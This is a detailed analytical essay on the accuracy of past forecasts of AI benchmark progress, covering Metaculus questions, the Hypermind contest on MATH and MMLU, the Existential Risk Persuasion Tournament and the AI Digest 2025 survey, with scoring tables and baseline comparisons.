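Three earlier analyses reached different conclusions from Prieto's, mostly because they used different questions. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. It covered 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen. Forecasters expected about 17 to resolve yes, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the probability of a number that low would have been only 2.5%. Dillon warned that they probably weren't independent, since a general slowdown in AI would affect many of them at once.

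This does not necessarily contradict the tournament's benchmark results. A yes-or-no question about a new achievement can resolve "no" because nobody attempted it, or because the people who did it never submitted it to a journal as the rules required. On the 16 numerical questions relevant to the pace of AI, Dillon found that eight results were faster than forecast and eight were slower. Only two fell in the middle half of the forecast, compared with the eight expected from well-calibrated forecasts, so these earlier forecasts were overconfident too.

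*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) gives a mean Brier score of 0.237 for questions in the site's artificial intelligence category, compared with 0.126 for all questions. The AI forecasts looked barely better than saying 50% every time. These figures are for the Community Prediction, a median weighted toward recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 in the same category.

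In the discussion of his post, Grilo also gave scores by the time left before a question resolved:

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

The table doesn't reliably show how skill changes with the forecast horizon, because each row covers a different set of questions and the last has only 13. The Community Prediction appears to lose all its skill by six months to a year, while the Metaculus Prediction appears to improve at longer horizons. Grilo noted that long-running questions more often resolve "no", which makes a low Brier score easier to achieve.

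Metaculus replied that the score of 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. It counted 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the Community Prediction still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence against the charge of guessing, since even perfect forecasters score badly on questions whose probabilities are near 50%, but, as Metaculus acknowledged, it doesn't show that the forecasts were well calibrated.

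On 88 continuous questions, the Community Prediction had a CRPS of 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat curve. That is a skill of 0.44, but the flat curve is the same weak baseline as before. The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse, at 0.103, probably because the community was already overconfident on these questions and the site's algorithm increased that overconfidence. The tournament's mean of 0.701 may therefore understate how well its entrants did, because Prieto scored the algorithm's version of their forecasts.

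### The questions due in December 2026

Metaculus scheduled several of the tournament's long-range benchmark questions to resolve on 13 December 2026, six years after the first of them opened. The median forecast for the best ImageNet accuracy on that date is about 93.7%, according to Metaculus' *Image classification index 2021-06-14* (2020). A 2021 Metaculus question on miniImageNet, a test in which a system learns to recognise new categories from one example of each, has a median forecast of 91%.

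Forecasters could revise their answers for years, so these displayed medians are not six-year forecasts. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020), for example, stayed open until February 2025, less than two years before the date being forecast. Testing six-year accuracy requires the forecasts as they stood in early 2021.

The median forecast for that question is 204, with a middle 50% range of 176 to 247. In Prieto's data, the index rose from 120.9 in June 2021 to 128.9 in February 2023. At that pace it would reach about 147 by December 2026, so forecasters will have been much too optimistic unless progress on these image tests sped up considerably.

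Recorded outcomes can also change. Prieto's data put the same index at 123.7 for January 2022, just above the median forecast. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) now gives the result as 121.13, just above the forecast's 25th percentile. Other questions have no usable outcome. Metaculus ruled one about the COCO record in January 2022 ambiguous, although it resolved a nearly identical question about a different version of the COCO score.

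## The Hypermind contest on four benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest that allows a cleaner comparison of horizons than the Metaculus tournament does. One group forecast the best score on the same four benchmarks for 30 June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They made their forecasts in about August 2021, so the horizons were roughly 10, 22, 34 and 46 months. If the errors grow with the horizon, a change of benchmark or forecasters can't be the reason.

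Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. MATH consists of competition problems for strong high school students and has no answer choices. The best system scored 6.9% on MATH in 2021. The benchmark's creators tested computer science undergraduates, who scored between 40% and 90%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. The other two benchmarks tested vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how often it correctly classifies small photographs that someone has altered to fool it.

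Hypermind recruited the forecasters, and Open Philanthropy paid for the work, probably through the $147,180 contract described in its *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*. Besides the four benchmark questions, the contest had two on geopolitics, as Steinhardt explained in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on his blog, Bounded Regret. The prizes totaled $30,000, but only $3,000 was for the 2022 forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average reward for a 2022 forecast on one benchmark was about $8.

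### The first year's results

By June 2022, three of the four benchmarks had advanced faster than the median forecast and one more slowly.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Reached | Miss in points | Miss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

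The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the crowd's 90% range. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have two or more such misses only about 5% of the time. These two questions probably weren't independent, because large language models set both records within about three months of each other (DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU and Google's Minerva on MATH).

Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that capabilities had advanced faster than expected while robustness, which he regards as a safety property, had advanced slower than expected. But a shortfall of 3.8 points on one test is weak evidence for a general pattern, and the forecasters had given some probability to a score that low.

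He had expected even less progress on MATH than the crowd did. In August 2021 he wrote that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. He suspected that the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse, but no researcher had registered a forecast that could confirm this.

Later accounts, such as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), describe the contestants as superforecasters, which makes the result sound more damning than it is. The contest appears to have been open to anyone, and Steinhardt later remarked that this group had not seemed especially good at AI questions, or else had not tried hard enough.

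### The first-year errors on the logit scale

The forecasters' expected progress on MATH can look large or small, depending on the scale. The table shows each rise from the 2021 score, which was 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU (for GPT-3).

| Benchmark | Forecast rise in points | Actual rise in points | Forecast rise in logits | Actual rise in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5.8 | 43.4 | 0.67 | 2.61 |
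| MMLU | 13.1 | 23.5 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

For MATH, the forecast rise is logit(0.127) − logit(0.069) = −1.93 + 2.60 = 0.67, and the actual rise is logit(0.503) − logit(0.069) = 0.01 + 2.60 = 2.61. The actual rise on MMLU becomes 0.99 if the score is rounded to 68%, as it often is.

The forecasters seem to have expected less than half as much progress on MATH as on MMLU in percentage points, but slightly more on the logit scale. The forecast rise on MATH, from 6.9% to 12.7%, would nearly double the odds that a system solves a problem, which is a substantial advance for ten months. The actual rise was 7.5 times the forecast in points but 3.9 times in logits, so the underestimate looks about half as large on the logit scale. For MMLU, where all the scores lie near the middle of the range, the ratio is 1.8 on either scale.

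The MATH forecast was still far off, missing by 1.94 logits. That is 4.4 times the MMLU miss, compared with 3.6 times when both are measured in percentage points. The forecasters had expected the odds of success on MATH to double, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold.

The ratios also depend on the starting score, which is disputable for MMLU. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, gave the record at the time as 49.8%, perhaps because he counted a model with extra training. With that starting score, the forecast rise is 0.29 logits and the actual rise is 0.74, a ratio of 2.5. The gap between forecast and outcome is 0.44 logits whatever the starting score, so it is the better quantity for a retrospective panel to score. Rescaling MMLU so that the 25% expected from guessing counts as zero raises the gap to 0.56 logits, which is still less than a third of the gap on MATH, where guessing earns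 almost nothing.

### MATH at four horizons

The crowd's median forecasts on MATH were 21% for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. The record in June 2023 was 69.6%. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a Metaculus question about the best score by January 2025, resolved at 94.8%. Since a record can't fall, the record was between 69.6% and 94.8% in June 2024 and at least 94.8% in June 2025, provided that the Hypermind and Metaculus questions counted the same kinds of system.

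| Date | Forecast | Reached | Miss in points | Miss in logits | Share of the actual rise that the crowd forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 | 1.94 | 13% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 | 2.15 | 22% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 69.6% to 94.8% | 38.6 to 63.8 | 1.63 to 3.70 | 27% to 38% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% | 42.8 to 48 | At least 2.82 | 48% to 51% |

The last column, in percentage points, is the forecast's skill against a baseline of no change, and it rises steadily with the horizon. In absolute terms, the forecasters were no better at forecasting four years ahead than one, but the baseline's error grew faster than theirs. The crowd's forecast for MATH in 2025 was off by over 40 points, but it still gave a much better rough idea of the score than the 2021 record did.

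Because scores were so near 100%, the growth in forecast errors is clearer in logits. The errors rose from 1.94 logits at ten months to at least 2.82 at 46 months, a modest increase for a horizon more than four times as long. Much of the four-year error, perhaps as much as two-thirds, had appeared by the end of the first year. The crowd expected scores to rise by a further 2.0 logits between June 2022 and June 2025, and they rose by at least 2.9, so its forecast of the pace after the first year was much less wrong.

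The crowd's forecasts were also less bold than they looked, because in logits they implied something close to a steady pace, with successive rises of 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88. In percentage points the rises were 5.8, 8.3, 10 and 21, and Steinhardt remarked in 2021 that the forecasts implied accelerating progress. Most of this apparent acceleration comes from the middle of the S-shaped curve, where the same rise in logits adds more points.

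The figure for 2025 is a lower limit. By that autumn, Metaculus had not made a final ruling on *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) or *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), which both follow the rules of the Hypermind questions. One model reached 97.3% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Using that score instead of 94.8% would increase the forecast's error by 0.68 logits, about as much as the entire rise that the crowd forecast for the first year. Score differences this close to the maximum may reflect a few faulty questions as much as any difference in ability.

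### The result that arrived on the closing day

Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. Steinhardt understood the timing to be a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high instead of the contest's largest underestimate.

The forecast for June 2023 strongly suggests that the forecasters were badly wrong about progress in AI and not just unlucky with a publication date, which would be hard to tell from the first forecast alone. The crowd expected a score of 21% by June 2023. Minerva alone scored more than twice that, and Google would surely have published the result by then. The exact closing day therefore has very little effect on the overall judgment of the forecasters, although it greatly affects their grade on the first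 question.

The choice of dates matters for a panel too. New records on a difficult benchmark can come in large, rare jumps, so a score on a single date can depend heavily on whether a jump comes before or after that date. Using several dates for the same benchmark reduces this problem, although a single jump will affect every later date.

### How far the contest's design explains the misses

Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be, and the limit varied by question. In 2021, before anyone knew the results, Lifland wrote that he would have liked to make all his forecasts substantially wider. Because of these limits, outcome percentiles and log scores make the forecasters look worse than they were. The limits have much less effect on the medians, so they can't explain why the crowd's central estimate for MATH was 12.7%.

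Lifland's account suggests that the cap mattered for MMLU but not for MATH. On MATH he had not used the full width available. He wanted to add a separate, small chance of a much higher score, which the site did not allow, but he thought it about 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. On MMLU he gave a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his 90% range.

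The forecasters also had little to extrapolate from, because the only published results on MATH when they started came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. The benchmark's creators had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if the trend continued. Better methods soon arrived. Minerva had extra training on technical text, wrote out its reasoning step by step, and chose its final answer by majority vote among many attempts. The voting added almost 17 points. Without it, Minerva would still have scored about 33%, and Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely.

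After the results came out, the AI researcher Owain Evans argued that scarce data is a good reason for a wide forecast. He pointed to LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. He suggested that even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged that he was speaking with hindsight. Lifland largely agreed in his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, writing that he had given too little weight to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise. On SuperGLUE, another such benchmark, systems had overtaken humans in about a year and a half. He also thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models.

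Lifland finished 70th of 146 in the first year, slightly above average, despite missing badly on both MATH and MMLU. The ranking only compares forecasters with each other, and most of the others had made the same mistake.

Low pay or a lack of skill might also have been a cause. Steinhardt could partly check both explanations, as well as the effect of the cap, because he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Its members forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using software that accepted a distribution of any shape. They saw roughly a one in four chance that it would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in June 2022.

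Samotsvety's median for 2026 was therefore below 50.3%, while the Hypermind crowd's median for 2025 was 52%. The specialists, with better pay and better software, expected slower progress than the crowd. This makes it hard to blame the misses mainly on Hypermind's interface or small prizes. The shortage of data could still explain them, since it affected both groups equally. Lifland, who also thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were too high, belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecasts and the group's may not be independent evidence.

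### The forecasts made after Minerva

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, after an hour's discussion with his research group. For MATH, he began with the trend since March 2021, a rise of about 2.9 points a month, which would take the record to 85% after another year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after the first big gains, so he assumed 60% of that pace and got 71%. He then listed ways to improve on Minerva and got 71% from those as well. He allowed about a 12% chance of no significant progress, then raised his median to 73% because the Metaculus crowd's forecast was slightly higher. His median for MMLU was 82%.

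The results were 69.6% on MATH and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that they fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Two good results can't establish that a forecaster is well calibrated, but Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, and most of the improvements he had listed for MATH occurred. He had forgotten that newer models would have more training data.

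The MATH result depended on a ruling that excluded a higher score from the same research paper. That score came from a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which added about 10 points but had been trained on data the rules excluded. Counting it would have moved the outcome from the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast to nearly the 70th. Steinhardt also judged ambiguous cases, which he admitted was not ideal. By August 2023 GPT-4 had reached 84.3% using a tool that runs code, and readers of his review disagreed about whether such a score should count on a test designed for people without calculators.

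Hypermind's forecasters did worse on MMLU in this second round. In July their median for June 2023 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt publicly called too low. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, with 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57, so a model that combined the two would reach:

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

The crowd's forecast for a year ahead was lower than what existing methods could already achieve. The round stayed open until mid-August, a month after his warning, but the result of 86.4% still fell far outside the crowd's range. The crowd did well on MATH, where its narrow range contained the result. One participant suspected that less informed forecasters had been drawn towards the current score because Hypermind displayed it, and wondered whether some forecasts were left over from the previous year.

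Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first and Hypermind last, with two groups from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in between. He based the ranking on only two benchmarks, and he had to judge the tournament's groups by their forecasts for 2024 before the outcomes were known.

Metaculus' longer forecasts from July 2022 may be more informative than the ranking. The median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 88%, and the record was at least 94.8%, so the forecast was 7 to 12 points too low almost three years ahead. The Hypermind crowd had missed by 37.6 points at ten months. The two crowds contained different people, but the larger difference is probably that the Metaculus crowd had seen Minerva's result. On this benchmark, whether a forecast was made before or after that breakthrough seems to have mattered more than its horizon.

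## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 to 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament was a study of threats to humanity, and it included forecasts of scores on MATH and MMLU. Hypermind was collecting its second round of forecasts that summer. The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts. (*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reverses these two numbers.) The participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, some about the year 2100.

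FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether accuracy on short-run forecasts was associated with particular beliefs about the long run. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views, and that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI.

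By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarises how the groups did.

### The four AI results

AI did better than either group expected on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. The third benchmark, QuALITY, consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages.

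| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The Olympiad question was about the year in which AI would win gold, so those figures are most naturally read as the probability of gold by 2025. FRI describes the benchmark figures as probabilities of the "achieved outcomes". This presumably means the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since the chance of any exact score would be tiny.

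Other published numbers fit this reading. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. A smooth curve through those two points gives a 21.4% chance of a score above roughly 87% to 89%. That range is consistent with the actual record, which was between 69.6% and 94.8%.

The superforecasters' 9.3% almost certainly comes from a late stage of the tournament. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had missed Minerva's 50.3%. The experts did not make this mistake, though Steinhardt notes that they may simply have heard about Minerva in time. By the later stage, at least one participant cited the failure of the first Hypermind forecasts as a warning against underestimating progress. A retrospective panel therefore shouldn't treat the tournament's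 forecasts as fully independent of Hypermind's.

A "domain expert" here is someone answering questions in their own field, so the experts' figures in the table come only from AI specialists, not from all 80 experts. On two other AI questions, about the arrival of very advanced systems, only five and nine domain experts gave forecasts, compared with around 30 superforecasters. If the numbers were similar for the benchmarks, replacing one or two of the experts could have changed their figures noticeably. One participant withdrew from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result months before the public did. Inside information like this can make a specialist's forecast accurate without any forecasting skill.

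### How strongly the results favour the experts

Both groups expected too little progress. A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on figures like those in the table. Converted to outcome percentiles, the experts' average is 75 and the superforecasters' is 90. (As before, 100 means the fastest progress.)

If the four results were independent, the chance that a well-calibrated group would do this badly is

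chance = s⁴ ÷ 24

where s is the sum of the group's four probabilities, provided that s is no more than 1. The experts' sum is 0.985, which gives a chance of 3.9%. The superforecasters' sum is 0.389, which gives 0.1%. But the results weren't independent, because general improvements in language models helped with all four. In the extreme case of a single shared surprise, the chances would be close to the averages in the table, about one in four for the experts and one in ten for the superforecasters. The experts' record is then unremarkable, and even the superforecasters' could be bad luck.

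The same issue affects the comparison between the groups. For independent events, we can multiply the ratios in the last column:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

The experts gave the four results together a probability of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. Someone who started with no opinion about which group understood AI better would now be 98% confident it was the experts.

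If all four results reflect the same surprise, a typical single ratio is a better guide. The geometric mean of the four ratios is 2.8 and the ratio of the averages is 2.5, so the evidence favours the experts by less than 3 to 1. The same undecided person would be only about 74% confident. Counting the three benchmarks as one surprise and the Olympiad as another gives about 10 to 1. The right ratio is probably nearer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1, because anyone who was too pessimistic about language models in 2022 would have been wrong on all four questions.

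These ratios are also biased toward whichever group expected more progress. A forecaster who was certain that AI would score 100% on every benchmark would have assigned 100% to "at least this score" and beaten everyone. The log score avoids this by using the probability density at the actual result. If the two groups' curves were bell-shaped and equally wide, using density would lower the benchmark ratios to about 1.7, 2.3 and 1.4, and the total from 65 to about 21. The experts' ranges for MATH and MMLU were narrower than the superforecasters', which would raise the total somewhat.

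The Olympiad contributes the largest ratio, and the timing of the gold-medal result involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) examines the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The contest usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard, but in 2025 it had only one hard problem. By Chen's ratings, only one other year since 2000 had so many easier problems. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the five easier problems, which was just enough for gold, and failed on the sixth. They might well have missed gold if there had been a second hard problem.

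This only partly excuses a forecast of 2.3%. Google's AlphaProof system had solved four of the six 2024 problems, including one that Chen rated harder than any of the five solved in 2025. AI was clearly close to gold by then, and the choice of problems affected the exact year more than the general pace. Leaving out the Olympiad reduces the independent total from 65 to 17 and barely changes the result for a single shared surprise.

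### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The AI results had little weight in that comparison because averaging over 38 questions shrinks a lead on four of them to about a tenth of its size. Many of the other questions concerned unlikely events, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Both groups gave these events low probabilities, so neither could gain much of a lead.

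The experts also did worse on some questions about green technology:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The AI and climate specialists both expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. This made the specialists more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The two groups of specialists were mostly different people, so this isn't evidence of a single group with a fixed bias. But the AI specialists' better forecasts may not reflect special insight. People may tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, and AI happened to be the field where high expectations were more accurate.

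### Simple baselines and the median forecast

Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. FRI says this is partly because the tournament included questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly.

A small example shows how hard it is to beat the no-change rule on the first kind of question. Suppose there are twenty possible disasters, each with a true probability of 3%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each one 3% and gets a Brier score of 0.0009 on each that doesn't happen. The no-change rule assigns 0% and gets a perfect score of 0 on those. The forecaster comes out ahead only if at least one disaster occurs. There is a 54% chance that none will, so the no-change rule will probably beat a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right. Under the log score,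 however, the rule would receive an infinite penalty if even one disaster occurred.

The participants lost to these rules but showed more skill than the educated members of the public whom FRI also tested. Those members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant ahead of about five in six of the others. There was weak evidence that this combined forecast was more accurate than the no-change rule, but none that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

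The baselines' overall success doesn't carry over neatly to AI. FRI's headline comparison covers all 38 questions together, but earlier scores on MATH and MMLU are enough for a rough reconstruction of what the two rules would have predicted for mid-2024:

| Benchmark | No change from mid-2022 | Trend in points | Trend in logits | Approximate record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50% | 100% | 98% | 87% to 89% |
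| MMLU | 68% | 92% | 85% | Just below 90% |

The records in the last column are estimates. The MATH figure comes from the experts' percentiles above. For MMLU, Steinhardt reports that in August 2023 Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the record would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The Metaculus median was 90.2%, so the superforecasters' 95th percentile must have been close to that. The superforecasters gave the actual result a 7.2% chance, so it was probably slightly below their 95th percentile.

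The no-change rule did badly on both benchmarks. On MATH, the experts' median forecast of 80% was closer to the result than either that rule or an extension of the trend from 6.9% in March 2021 to Minerva's 50.3%, which overshot. On MMLU, extending the trend from 43% in 2020 to 67.5% in 2022 gives a forecast within about five points of the record on either scale. That forecast was probably better than the superforecasters', which implied a 1-in-14 chance of such a result.

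The trend baseline for MATH also depends heavily on its starting date. A trend drawn the day before Minerva's result would have been almost flat and missed by around 80 points. For the Olympiad, a no-change rule would have given no chance of gold and done worse than both groups, while a trend rule needs a series of earlier scores to extend. Trend extrapolation therefore arguably matched the forecasters on AI, but only on two benchmarks and from a favourable starting point.

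### Accuracy and beliefs about the long run

FRI found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy results therefore don't help decide whether to trust the forecasters who were more worried about AI in the long run or those who were less worried.

This result counts against using the tournament to dismiss either the sceptics about AI risk or the worried participants as poor forecasters in general. FRI concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are more credible.

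It would be wrong, though, to infer that forecasting skill has nothing to do with judging long-term risks. An accuracy score from 38 questions, many of them on related subjects, contains a lot of luck, which hides any real relationship. Suppose that true skill had a correlation of 0.4 with people's estimates of AI risk, but luck accounted for 80% of the variation in their scores. The measured correlation would be

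0.4 × √0.2 ≈ 0.18

With all 169 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderately strong relationship. The two sides also gave similar forecasts on many short-run questions despite disagreeing about the long run, so the outcomes of those questions do little to show which side forecasts better.

On the AI questions, the AI experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters and were closer to the truth. The evidence favors the experts' view of speed by something like 3 to 1. Specialists were also more worried about AI in the long run, but the evidence on speed supports giving those worries more weight only to the extent that the disagreement about risk comes from a disagreement about speed. Two people who agree that AI will win Olympiad gold in 2025 can still disagree about whether it will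 endanger anyone.

### The questions due in 2030

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts were made. FRI hopes the results will show whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk. The AI questions include US spending on computer research and development, the share of US GDP from software and information services, labour force participation in OECD countries, and developers' spending on the largest AI experiment. Other questions cover global temperature, green hydrogen, carbon capture, solar and wind power, nuclear weapons and public health emergencies.

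The tournament also collected forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for 2030, but these will probably reveal little. The MATH record is already so close to 100% that expecting more progress can give one forecaster almost no advantage over another.

Question 51 was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, but only five domain experts answered. The figure for all experts was 3%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the domain experts over the superforecasters by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, the result will be almost no evidence either way, since it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1.

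In a related question, forecasters estimated the date of the first publicly known advanced AI. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The domain experts' median was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2100. An arrival in 2030 would fall just inside the experts' range and five years before the start of the superforecasters'. If advanced AI has not arrived by then, both forecasts could still be right.

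## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a project that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, asked people to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The survey's benchmark results were known in about twelve months, whereas some questions in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament will not resolve for years. The survey is a useful comparison for the multi-year records because it shows how well people forecast one year ahead.

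AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and 421 people responded. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The corresponding date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 2047, but AI Impacts asked about machines that can do every task, while AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what a typical machine learning researcher would have forecast.

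### The five benchmarks

Between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question. The survey's forecast is the median of their individual medians, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. (The AI Futures Project is a research group that worked on the survey with AI Digest.)

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
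|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

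There are two columns of starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, with much higher scores on two of the benchmarks.

On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the forecasts missed by 7.1, 20, 12.6 and 0.7 points, an average of 10.1. The 2021 Hypermind crowd missed by an average of 13.5 points at ten months, mainly because of MATH. On its other three benchmarks, the average miss was only 5.5 points. Small misses are easier when scores barely move, so judging the forecasts by their errors requires a baseline.

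### How the starting score changes the skill

The simplest baseline is no change. From the first published starting scores, its average error is

(25.9 + 47.0 + 48.1 + 38.7) ÷ 4 = 39.9 points

so the forecasters' skill was 1 − 10.1/39.9 = 0.75. From the scores updated after o3, the baseline's error falls to

(9.2 + 47.0 + 48.1 + 16.7) ÷ 4 = 30.3 points

and the skill falls to 0.67, although the forecasts and outcomes are the same.

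Neither set of starting scores is quite right. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain that o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified was the best of five attempts, but the survey allowed only one. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%. On Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. With both scores corrected and o3's 24% used for FrontierMath, the baseline's error is 30.2 points. The skill is still 0.67 because the two corrections almost cancel out.

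The choice matters much more for a single benchmark:

| Starting score for SWE-bench Verified | Error of no change | Forecast's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 55.0%, first published | 25.9 points | 0.73 |
| 62%, best under the rules | 18.9 points | 0.62 |
| 71.7%, o3 with five attempts | 9.2 points | 0.23 |

On the logit scale, the last comparison reverses. Predicting no change from o3's score would have missed by 0.51 logits, slightly less than the forecast's 0.55.

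A baseline of no change is also easy to beat in a year when scores rose so fast. Extrapolating the trend would be a harder baseline to beat, but most of these benchmarks were too new to have a trend. On OSWorld, the record doubled from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% by the end of the year. Extending that pace for another year gives about 43% if the trend is linear in percentage points, or 54% if it is linear in logits. The forecast of 60% was closer than either to the actual result of 72.6%.

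### The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath

The 0.7-point miss on FrontierMath makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because it comes from combining two groups that were both wrong. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before o3's announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high. About a third of the people on the survey's leaderboard had answered before the announcement. With a different mix of early and late answers, the combined median could have missed by much more.

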